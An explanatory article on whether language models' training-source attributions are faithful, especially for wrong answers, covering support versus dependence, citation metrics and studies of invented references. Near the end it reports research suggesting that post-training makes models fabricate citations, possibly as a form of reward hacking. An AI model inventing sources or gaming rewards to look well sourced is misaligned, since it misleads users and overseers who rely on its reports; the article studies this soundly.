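# Are language models' training-source attributions faithful when the answer is wrong?

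## What it means to credit an answer to a training source

Training-source attribution links a language model's answer to a document or group of documents in the data the model learned from. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next words. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, called the training corpus, and it can then answer many questions without consulting a document. Sometimes the model names a source for its answer, or someone uses a tool to find one. People want these attributions for checking facts, settling copyright disputes and tracking down errors. Tracking down errors has the strictest requirement, that the source actually helped produce the answer, because a document that only looks relevant doesn't help anyone fix the mistake.

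### How a fact gets into a model

A language model retains what it learns in training as a set of weights, typically billions of adjustable numbers. A training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the weights so that those words become slightly more probable. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process for individual facts. They resumed the training of OLMo, an open model, and every 100 steps inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The probability of a passage's key phrases rose immediately after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. They argue that a model acquires a fact by accumulating small gains, which later training partly reverses. Knowledge that a model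 can recall from training, without a document to read, is usually called parametric knowledge, or knowledge in the weights.

This procedure does not record which source a fact came from. Each document's update changes the same weights as the updates from all the others, and training keeps only their combined effect. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) compare the process to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. Their small models, trained on invented biographies, first learned the overall distribution of birthplaces and employers, and learned which employer went with which person only after a plateau. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI*, a company page about its training practices, also contrasts a model with a database.

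A document's title or web address can be part of the training text, but the model only learns to predict it like any other text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, attribute ordinary models' poor citations to this neglect of sources in training, and tried training models with an identifying code in every document. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) borrows the psychological term "source amnesia", which means recalling something but not where one learned it. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a person with source amnesia may once have known the source, whereas ordinary training doesn't teach a model to connect a fact with its source.

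In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database for relevant passages and places them in the prompt, so the model reads them while it answers. The possible sources are then few and known, and an experimenter can delete one and ask again within seconds. The model's stored working state also keeps a trace of how the answer was produced, which can affect what the model later says about its source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer short factual questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt. They then altered the stored state, and only afterwards asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Swapping or deleting the document after the model had answered never changed the reply. Replacing the state built up during the question and answer, while keeping the words the same, changed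 the reply in every run that qualified for the test. The experiments do not establish that such replies are accurate in general. A training document is not held in this working state, and whatever it left is in the weights, mixed with everything else the model learned.

### Three ways to name a training source

The most direct way to credit an answer to a training source is to have the model name the source. A user can ask for a reference, or developers can train the model to produce a document identifier, which is a title or code they have attached to each training document. The model generates the citation by the same word-by-word prediction as the answer, so the citation can be wrong whether or not the answer is right.

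Training-data attribution calculates which training examples affected an output, without relying on what the model says about its sources. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built one such method, TrackStar, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For each training passage, TrackStar calculates the direction in which the passage would move the model's weights and compares it with the direction that would make the answer more probable. The passages whose directions match most closely are called the answer's proponents. The team ran TrackStar on a model with 8 billion weights, using all 365 million passages of its training corpus.

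A text search requires much less mathematics. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes about four and a half seconds per response. Unlike retrieval, it runs after the model has answered and doesn't affect the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it.

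### Support and dependence

The two relations in that warning are easy to confuse. A source supports an answer if it states or entails the answer, even if the model never used the source. An answer depends on a source if the model would have given that answer less often, or not at all, without the source.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, formally distinguish corroborative attribution, their term for support, from contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution compares only the answer and the source, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model. Contributive attribution concerns a particular model, which it compares with a second model trained on the same data without a given source. The comparison can use either the probabilities that the two models assign to the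 original answer or their actual replies. In the paper's example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without the source answers "3,475,000 meters", the source made no difference to the content, but if it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did make a difference.

A document in the model's context can support an answer without having produced it, and the reverse can also happen. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a model that already has the capital of Germany in its weights, answers "Berlin", and then cites a retrieved page that agrees. They call this post-rationalization, and it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their experiment. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant and asked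 again. They found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from memory. The rates vary widely with model and method. The standard check, whether the passage entails the claim, did no better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. This is expected, because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it has just written.

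The clearest evidence that the training documents supporting an answer can differ from those influencing it comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, who compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search. The keyword search was better at finding support, placing a passage that stated the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. The team then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and those from the keyword search raised it by 0.83%. The extra step is only a substitute for removing a passage and retraining, which is infeasible at this scale. Still, the passages with the most effect were often not the ones containing the fact. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa,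 but the passage ranked as most influential was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu.

Papers use "attribution" both for a source's support for an answer and for the answer's dependence on a source. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues reserve it for support and call dependence "influence". Other papers do nearly the reverse, so a reported attribution score means little unless the reader knows which relation it measures. It is safest to use "attribution" for any statement or calculation that links an answer to a source, and to say separately whether the source supports the answer and whether the answer depends on it.

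### When an attribution is faithful

A faithful attribution names every source the answer depends on and no others. An attribution can fail by crediting a source the answer does not depend on (false attribution) or by leaving out a source the answer does depend on (omission).

This follows the standard that Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) set in *Did the Model Use That?* for information supplied with a question, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. When a model's answer matches what the information pointed to, they ask the question four more times without the information and count how often the same answer comes back. They classify the information as influential if the answer returns at most once, and as not influential if it returns three or four times. If it returns twice, they leave the case unscored. The classification does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

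This is harder to apply to training documents because many of them repeat the same facts. Thousands of pages give Berlin as the capital of Germany, and removing any one of them would not change the model's answer. Strictly, the answer depends on the group of pages rather than on any single page, so the credit would go to the group. Khalifa's team avoided this problem by building BioCite, a corpus of 100,000 synthetic documents in which each fact occurs in exactly one document. Each document mixes facts about two or more invented people. One sample document has the code bro-goo-aus-joh, made from the surnames of the four people in it. Its eight sentences include "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams" and "Kyle Goodwin works at Campari Group".

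In a constructed example, not a result from the paper, someone asks a model trained on this corpus where Lora Johnston works. The model answers, "Lora Johnston works at Campari Group", and cites bro-goo-aus-joh.

The document lists a different employer for her, so it does not support that answer, and anyone who checked the citation would mark it wrong. But the error may well have come from that document, where her name and Kyle Goodwin's employer appear within a few sentences of each other. If the model would not have produced "Campari Group" without the document, the citation is faithful.

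Some published definitions would not allow this. Wallat and colleagues require a faithful citation both to have a causal effect on the statement and to support it. The rule in Zhou and colleagues has a similar result, because it counts information as non-influential whenever the final answer differs from the one the information pointed to. Both choices are defensible, since a reader who follows up a citation expects to find the claim there. But they exclude a document whose true sentence the model garbled, and someone trying to explain an error may need to find that document. Defining faithfulness by dependence alone allows it to count as a source.

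### What can lie behind a wrong answer

The faithful credit for a wrong answer depends on how the error arose. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of false statements by language models, sorts errors by whether the training corpus contains the correct fact (Type A), an incorrect fact or one that misleads out of context (Type B), or neither (Type C). An error can be both Type A and Type B, since a corpus may contain both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites claiming he was born in Kenya. Finding out how often each type occurs requires searching real corpora, but conceptually the types correspond roughly to three origins of error.

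A source may state the error. If the model had learned "Lora Johnston works at Campari Group" from another document containing that sentence, a faithful attribution would name that document, and crediting bro-goo-aus-joh would be a false attribution. The other document would both support the answer and be the one the answer depends on, so citing it would pass every check even though the answer is false. BioCite's construction excludes this possibility, but it is common on the open web.

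The model may also have misremembered a correct source, as when it mixes up Lora Johnston with Kyle Goodwin. The faithful attribution is then to that source, even though it contradicts the answer, so any check that the source supports the answer will reject it.

The remaining possibility is that the wrong answer is a guess with no particular source. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On a measure of how strongly two terms occur together, "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Such an association builds up over many documents, none of which need mention Adve. Zucchet and colleagues found a clearer case in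 models trained on biographies. As soon as the models had learned facts about the people in the training data, they also began giving confident wrong details about people who were not in it. To attribute a guess faithfully, a model should name no document, because crediting any single one would be false, however apt it looked.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model misremembered or guessed. The correct fact about Adve was very probably in the training data, which would make the error Type A, but whatever page contained it seems to have had no influence on the answer. Showing that the fact reached the weights would not settle the question either. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. A model may complete a passage about where the band Oasis played its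 first gig but fail when asked which band first played at that club. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model twenty invented facts one after another. In 54 cases, the model ended up failing every question about a fact but kept a median of 69% of the original rise in that fact's probability. A document can therefore measurably change the weights even when the wrong answer comes from somewhere else.

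In the constructed example, training a second model without bro-goo-aus-joh would show whether the first model's citation was faithful. If the second model names Campari Group as Lora Johnston's employer just as often, the first model was guessing, perhaps because Campari Group is a common employer in the corpus, and the citation was false. If the second model gives that answer less often or never, the citation was faithful.

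A citation can also fail this test when the answer is right. Suppose the first model had answered "Microsoft Teams" and cited the same document. The answer would be true, and the document would support it word for word. But if the second model, trained without the document, also answers "Microsoft Teams", then the document was not needed to produce the answer, and the citation is unfaithful.

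## Precision, recall and the answers that get scored

Training a second model without the cited document is the direct way to test a citation, but repeating this for thousands of citations takes far too much compute. Most studies instead define a correct citation in advance and count how often a model or tool produces one, using measures from document search. The scores depend heavily on that definition and on which answers are included in the count.

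### The measures

Citation precision and citation recall apply to models that attach citations to their answers. Hits@k, Recall@10 and mean reciprocal rank apply to ranked lists of candidate documents, such as those from keyword search or training-data attribution. A model that has learned document identifiers can also produce a ranked list if the experimenter takes its ten most probable identifiers instead of only the first. The gold document is the one the test's authors recorded as containing the correct answer.

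| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | right citations ÷ all citations given | 7 of 10 citations are right: 70% |
| Citation recall | claims with a right citation ÷ all claims | 6 of 8 claims have a right citation: 75% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | precision 50%, recall 100%: 67% |
| Hits@k | questions with the gold document in the top k ÷ all questions scored | a gold document in third place counts for Hits@10 but not for Hits@1 |
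| Recall@10 | true sources in the top 10 ÷ all true sources | 4 of 5 true sources are in the top 10: 80% |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | average over questions of 1 ÷ rank of the first true source | first true sources at ranks 1, 2 and 4: (1 + ½ + ¼) ÷ 3 = 0.58 |

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives the extreme example of a response that cites every page on the internet for every statement, which would have high recall and very low precision. A model that cites rarely, and only for the easiest claims, has high precision and low recall.

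Scoring is more complicated when one statement has several citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) uses an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text implies another. A statement's recall is 1 if all its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. A citation counts towards precision if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with citations, explains that a citation meets the second condition if its passage entails the claim by itself or if the remaining passages do not entail the claim. For example, if one passage gives a woman's birthplace and another her year of birth, both citations count for a sentence that states both facts. If the sentence also names her employer, and no cited passage does, none of its citations count towards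 precision.

Researchers use the name Recall@10 for two different quantities. By the formula in the table, it is the share of all true sources that reach the top ten, which cannot be high when there are many more than ten sources. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, taught a model invented facts, each of which appeared in dozens of training examples. They then ranked candidate examples with TracIn, a method that compares the weight changes two examples would cause. On average 99.5% of TracIn's top ten were true sources, yet its Recall@10 was only 8% because each fact had dozens of sources. Chang and colleagues use Recall@10 for the share of facts that have at least one passage stating them in the top ten. By that definition TracIn would have scored 100%, since a true source always came first. Under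 the first definition, a longer list can make high recall possible. In one *DATE-LM* (2025) test, each of the 285 facts has ten supporting examples, and recall is measured over the top fifty.

Recall also requires a full list of the true sources. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) points out that the number of relevant documents in large, changing collections is usually unknown, so nobody can calculate recall there. The same is true of a training corpus drawn from the web, which is why most studies that report recall use small corpora whose documents the researchers labelled or wrote themselves.

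### Two tests of a right citation

A citation passes the entailment test if the cited document entails the model's answer. It passes the gold-document test if it names the document on record for that question, regardless of the model's answer.

*CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores citations both by support and by agreement with a label. The researchers trained models to cite documents from their training corpus by title. A long answer contains several claims and has no single gold document, so GPT-4.1 split it into claims, and an entailment model checked each claim against the most relevant 512-token segments of the cited documents. For short answers, which each have one gold document, the researchers compared the cited title with the gold title. They report the results side by side as "citation precision", although the term means support for long answers and agreement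 with a label for short ones.

For right answers the two tests mostly agree. The main exception is a fact that several documents state, where citing a document other than the gold one passes the entailment test but fails the gold-document test. When the answer is wrong, the tests disagree. In the constructed example of Lora Johnston, the citation beside the wrong employer names the document that records her real one, so it passes the gold-document test and fails the entailment test. If the model had instead cited a document that wrongly placed her at Campari Group, both results would be reversed.

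Huang and colleagues found that their best 7-billion-weight model, tested on short questions about fictional documents, cited the gold document but gave a wrong answer in 6.2% of examples. In another 7%, it cited a document that supported its answer but was not the gold one. If none of the gold documents in the first group supports the model's wrong answer, scoring citations by whether they support the answer, rather than whether they match the gold document, would change the verdict for about one example in eight. The overall score would barely change, because the two groups nearly cancel out.

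The 6.2% matter most for tracing errors, but neither test can show whether the model garbled the gold document or guessed the answer and then picked a title that resembled the question.

A wrong answer can also pass the entailment test. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the question is why so many drugs cause dry mouth. The model wrote several supported statements about how common the side effect is but never gave a reason, so its answer scored 0 for correctness and 1 for citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* prioritizes citation recall because recall ["entails a well-supported and truthful answer"]. That is reasonable if the passages are reliable, but a training corpus contains many documents that support false answers.

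### Which answers go into the count

Studies that score only right answers leave these cases out. Khalifa and colleagues calculate Hits@1 and Hits@10 only where the model answered correctly. Akyürek's team score only facts that the model failed to produce before some extra training and produced correctly afterwards. This is reasonable, because the sentences in that training presumably taught the model those facts, whereas nobody knows which sentences, if any, led to a wrong answer. But a method with 75% recall on right answers could have any recall on wrong ones. The restriction also makes models hard to compare, because a weaker model's score covers fewer, and probably easier, questions.

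Adding the wrong answers back to the evaluation doesn't test whether their attributions are faithful if the search is still for the correct fact. Chang and colleagues split their results by whether the model had predicted the fact correctly, and TrackStar's Recall@10 was 0.489 for facts the model got right and 0.515 for those it got wrong. Both figures are for retrieving passages that state the true fact. They suggest that such passages are about as easy to find whether or not the model knows the fact, but they don't show where its wrong answers came from.

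Guesses raise a further difficulty. A guess has no true source, so its recall would be zero divided by zero. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which traces the behaviour of AI agents to earlier steps in their work, accordingly defines Recall@K only for cases with at least one true source. Precision gives no credit for rightly naming no source, because an answer without a citation adds nothing to either side of the fraction. Precision does fall when a model attaches a document to a guess, but it falls just as much when the model cites the wrong document for a sound answer. Only a separate rate isolates the error:

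false-attribution rate = answers with no source that carry a citation ÷ all answers with no source

If a model makes 50 guesses and attaches a document to 30 of them, the rate is 60%.

Other fields already use measures like this. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) tests programs that extract clauses from contracts. It calculates how often a program returns a passage when the contract does not answer the question. This rate is undefined for any test without unanswerable questions, including an attribution benchmark built only from facts with known sources. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026), on finding facts about African companies on the web, adds unanswerable queries and scores abstention separately.

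A system that never cites anything has a false-attribution rate of zero, so the rate has to be read together with recall. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on answers with and without a source, is one way to combine the two.

### One thousand questions, two systems

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter which answers are scored. Two systems each answer 1,000 questions, getting 800 right and 200 wrong. Every cited answer has one citation, which counts as supported if the cited document entails the answer.

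| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a citation | 800 | 560 |
| Right answers with a supported citation | 600 | 520 |
| Wrong answers with a citation | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong answers with a supported citation | 20 | 20 |
| Precision over all citations | 620 ÷ 1,000 = 62% | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% |
| Recall over right answers | 600 ÷ 800 = 75% | 520 ÷ 800 = 65% |
| Precision on wrong answers | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
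| Share of cited answers that are right | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 560 ÷ 600 = 93% |

A study that reported only recall over right answers would rank System A first, even though nine in ten of System A's citations on wrong answers lead to a document that doesn't support the answer.

System B is better for someone who reads the answers without opening the citations. Its answers are right 93% of the time when it cites a document and 60% of the time (240 of 400) when it doesn't, so a cited answer is more likely to be right. System A cites a document for every answer, so the presence of a citation doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

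The choice is different for someone who opens every citation and keeps only the supported answers. Of those, 97% are right with System A (600 of 620) and 96% with System B (520 of 540), which is nearly the same. System A yields 80 more right answers but requires checking 400 more citations. It is the better choice if checking takes little effort and a missing source has serious consequences.

Both systems find a supporting document for 20 of the 200 wrong answers, but a user has to open 200 documents to find them with System A and only 40 with System B. System B is therefore better if the aim is to find documents that state the error. But System A's 180 unsupported citations may include correct documents that the model garbled. The table doesn't show how many do, or whether System B was right to cite nothing for 160 wrong answers, which is correct if the answer was a guess and an omission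 otherwise. System A cites a document for every answer, so its false-attribution rate is 100% if any of its answers were guesses.

Commercial chatbots that search the web often cite sources nearly as frequently as System A. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports on six models that were told to cite any sources they consulted when answering questions about the news. GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited at least one in 84.7% and was accurate 93.7% of the time. Across the six models, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. The comparison shows that frequent citation is a poor reason to trust one chatbot over another, but six models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and comparing models cannot show whether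 one model's cited answers are more reliable than its uncited ones.

### The FastTrack objection

Fact tracing means finding the training examples behind a model's factual statement. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) object in *FASTTRACK* that earlier work scores a different task from the one it sets. Akyürek and colleagues set out to find the examples that caused a model to state a fact, but they score the results against a list of examples that express the fact.

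The objection is slightly harsh, because Akyürek's team tried to bring the answer key closer to the causes by choosing facts that the model had learned only during the extra training. They also acknowledged that a model could work out that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu, which their key would miss. But an experiment in *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an influence method of the same name, had already shown how far the key could be from the causes. It removed different sets of texts from the benchmark's training data, repeated the extra training and measured how much accuracy fell on facts the model had previously got right. Accuracy fell by 12% without the texts in the answer key, by 10% without those a keyword search ranked highest, and by 34% without those TRAK selected.

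On the benchmark itself, keyword search scored higher, with an MRR of 0.77 against 0.42 for TRAK. The benchmark therefore gave the lower score to the method that was better at finding what the model depended on. The paper suggests several reasons why removing every text that states a fact might do so little damage. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the model may combine facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern, inferring from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" that someone from Korea is Korean. The model had also been through earlier training, which the experiment did not change.

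The gap seems smaller for invented facts, which cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. For these facts, Akyürek and colleagues found that 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results were true sources, compared with 52% for keyword search. However, they ranked only a shortlist that always included the true sources.

Chen and colleagues address this by redefining fact tracing to match the answer key, as the task of finding training data that supports a statement. Their system, FastTrack, groups the corpus into clusters and has a language model label each cluster with keywords. It then finds the clusters whose keywords match a given statement, and a language model judges whether each text in them supports it. On the benchmark's real facts, FastTrack reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for keyword search and 0.02 for TracIn.

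This makes the evaluation consistent and suits anyone who wants to check a fact, but it doesn't help with faithfulness, because FastTrack never examines the model that gave the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the statement is that Granny Smith apples have bright green skin. FastTrack accepts a text that says so and rejects one that says the skin is yellow. If a model had answered "yellow", the same procedure would credit the second text. That text might well be the origin of the error, but FastTrack would credit it even if the model had guessed.

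When a model garbles a correct document, FastTrack would reject that document as the source and, if no other text stated the error, return nothing. It should also return nothing for a guess, so an empty result would not distinguish a misremembered document from a guess. Chen and colleagues suggest that their approach can help detect hallucinations, and an empty result could be a useful warning that an answer lacks support. However, their tests do not measure how reliable that warning would be, because every statement in them has at least one supporting text in the corpus.

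## References that ordinary models give for false claims

Most language models have no special training in citing what they learned from, but they will usually name a source when asked. Some of these sources do not exist. An invented reference is always a false attribution, because no answer can depend on a document that nobody wrote, so the share of a model's references that are invented is a lower limit on the share that are false attributions. Even when a reference is real, it may not support the answer, and the answer may not depend on it.

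### ChatGPT's references for right and wrong answers

*ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik, 2023) reports an early test that put 160 questions from crop growers and agricultural scientists to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and asked for evidence such as research articles or Wikipedia pages. An agricultural scientist judged 13.1% of the answers fully right, 37.5% partly right and 49.4% wrong. Of the 450 references ChatGPT gave, 385 (86%) did not exist. The citations for invented articles often included a real journal, a volume and issue that matched the year, and real researchers, some of them from medicine. Most of the real references were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess from the topic.

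The references were no better when the answer was right. The team checked whether 50 references that it could locate contained what ChatGPT attributed to them. Five did fully, six did partly and 39 did not. The published percentages imply that 2 of the 9 references beside fully right answers (22%) at least partly supported what was attributed to them, compared with 5 of the 19 beside wrong answers (26%). All five references that gave full support accompanied answers that were wrong or only partly right. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference, and the team did not report whether invented references were more common beside wrong answers.

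In one of the five, ChatGPT gave a good citation but a bad answer. Asked how phosphorus affects soil carbon after a farmer introduces a pasture, it cited a real journal article with very good evidence on the subject, but its answer did not discuss phosphorus. The citation would probably pass a gold-document test. However, the answer had so little to do with the article that ChatGPT more likely matched a title to the question than drew on the article's contents.

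### Asking for evidence that a falsehood is true

Unlike that study, in which ChatGPT made its own mistakes, the scientific-attribution test in *HALoGEN* gives models claims already known to be false, such as "Chloroquine can cure coronavirus", and asks them to find references. Of the nearly 1,800 prompts, 800 use claims based on Hetionet, a database of biological relationships. Another 817 combine a question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a wrong answer to it. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims checked against abstracts, contributed 100 claims that the evidence contradicts, and the last 62 are misconceptions about COVID-19.

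A program looked up the title of every reference in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. It calculated the invented share for each response and then averaged over the responses in which the model did not decline. Results for six of the 14 models were:

| Model | Prompts declined | References invented when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 33% |
| Llama-3 70B | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 62% |
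| Alpaca 7B | 97% | 72% |
| OLMo 7B | 5% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 78% |

Of the 14 models, GPT-4 invented the smallest share of its references and Mistral 7B the largest. Alpaca 7B got the best overall score on this test because it rarely answered, and the benchmark counts declining as the correct response. When it did answer, most of its references were invented.

The paper warns that a real reference may not support the claim, and leaves measuring this to later work. Two thirds of GPT-4's references were real, but the claims were false, so many of those papers probably said something else. The test also had no matching set of true claims, so it cannot show whether models invent more references for false claims than for true ones.

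The test has another limit as evidence about faithfulness. Because the prompt supplies the claim, the model is giving a reference for someone else's statement rather than a source for its own answer. The test measures how readily a model makes false claims look scientifically supported. That is a serious problem, but a model could do badly here and still name the right source for its own errors. *HALoGEN* searched training corpora for the origins of some other kinds of error, but not for these references.

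### "According to Wikipedia"

Instead of asking for a particular document, a user can ask a model to draw on a whole collection. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added instructions to ordinary questions, the most effective being "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". They measured the effect with what they call the QUIP-Score:

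QUIP-Score = 25-character sequences in the output that also occur in the corpus ÷ all 25-character sequences in the output

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Wikipedia pages score 99.9% against Wikipedia, and random documents from a large mixed collection score 17%, so a score must be well above 17% to mean much. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the instruction raised ChatGPT's overlap score from 32.8% to 37.0%, while the share of exactly right answers rose from 32.9% to 33.9%. Across the models and question sets, the relative gain in overlap ranged from 5% to 105%.

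Outputs with more overlap tended to contain fewer fabrications. In samples of 50 outputs, 20% of those scoring below 0.25 contained a fabrication, compared with 6% of those above 0.75. Weller and colleagues say that the method allows provable attribution to large sources such as Wikipedia, though not to individual documents. But it proves only that the matching words are in Wikipedia. The model could have learned them from another page, because other websites copy Wikipedia extensively and many five-word phrases are common.

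For short questions, the model answers first and explains afterwards, and the score covers only the explanation. A model could therefore guess the answer and then write an explanation full of Wikipedia's phrases.

The control prompts also suggest that the instructions do not simply control whether the model uses a source. Telling ChatGPT not to use any information from Wikipedia lowered its score on Natural Questions only from 32.8% to 32.0%, whereas telling it to use information from Reddit lowered the score to 26.5%. If the instructions determined which knowledge the model used, banning Wikipedia should have lowered the score more. It seems more likely that they mostly change the writing style, and that Reddit's style is further from an encyclopedia's.

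An answer can also become better "grounded" and still be wrong. The researchers asked GPT-J, a small open model, to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan about what "only you" can do (prevent forest fires). With the Wikipedia instruction, it answered "Only you can remember" and added an explanation of human memory. That explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia than the one it gave without the instruction. Wikipedia's text on memory may well have shaped the explanation, but the overlap score doesn't show where the wrong slogan came from.

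### Checking a reference by asking again

A model's own replies can help expose an invented reference. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for exact matches. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, and the worst model, Llama 2 13B, invented 76.7%. Many invented titles blended real ones.

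The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and counted how often the model said yes. In the indirect method, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, then had the model estimate how far the lists of authors agreed. When asked about a survey called "Communication Complexity and Applications", for example, a model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session and entirely different researchers in another, which suggests that the title was invented.

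The indirect method was the best single method for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, but for GPT-4 the best direct question had a slightly higher AUC (0.887 versus 0.878). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Consistent replies therefore show that the model strongly associates certain names with the words of a title. This is usually because the work exists, but a close resemblance to a famous work can have the same effect.

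Consistency is thus a fairly good signal that a reference exists, but a poor signal that the answer came from it. A model might name a paper's authors correctly every time and still have learned the claim from a newspaper. It might also be just as consistent when the claim is false. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish groundedness in the training data from correctness, using the myth that people use only 10% of their brains as an example. A model that had read the myth on many pages could confidently repeat it and cite a well-known paper on the brain as its source.

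Repetition is still a useful filter for references from newer models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, sent the same requests to ten models three times each. References were real 88.9% of the time when a model gave them at least twice, and 95.6% of the time when at least three models gave them. However, this filter favours famous papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated without a search tool. Only 40–50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A model that habitually names the best-known paper on a subject will often name one that agrees with its answer, wherever the answer actually came from.

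### Invented references in 2026

Newer models still invent references when they cannot search the web, but their rates vary widely. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 375,440 computer science citations from 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. The range in Naser's audit was 11.4% to 56.8%. Newer models were not always better in that audit; for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, while the older Haiku 3.5 invented 48.8%.

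Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison over time in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across all the models, which date from March 2023 to May 2026, 55.4% of responses contained an invented reference. The rate was lower, but still 35.3%, for the five models released in 2026. Stronger models have come out since.

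Some models have also begun declining to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts, which helped it achieve the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2% of all responses. But the rate was 21.3% among responses that gave a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined, and its rate was only 13.0%. Opus 4.8's refusals are only a rough guide to what it can recall, because if it had declined whenever it had no real reference to give, all the references it gave would have been real.

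How much a model can recall also depends on the field. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai court cases. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models recalled any Thai law. Checking that a source exists is a weaker test in law than in science. Sections of a law are numbered, so a guessed number often matches a real section, whereas a guessed title seldom matches a real paper. A model could therefore invent very few sections and still cite the wrong ones for the case.

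Training models to be helpful may cause part of the remaining problem. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had also been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine, and a third had no correct citation. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in most of the base models.

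Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers for looking well sourced, but the results do not settle this. The hypothesis predicted that the increase would be concentrated on the questions where inventing a citation was most tempting, but it was not, and ordinary obedience to the request could explain the rest. Either way, much of the citing seems to result from the request. In Naser's audit, the ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for them. A reference that appears only on request may still be accurate, but there is little reason to treat it as a record of where the model learned something.

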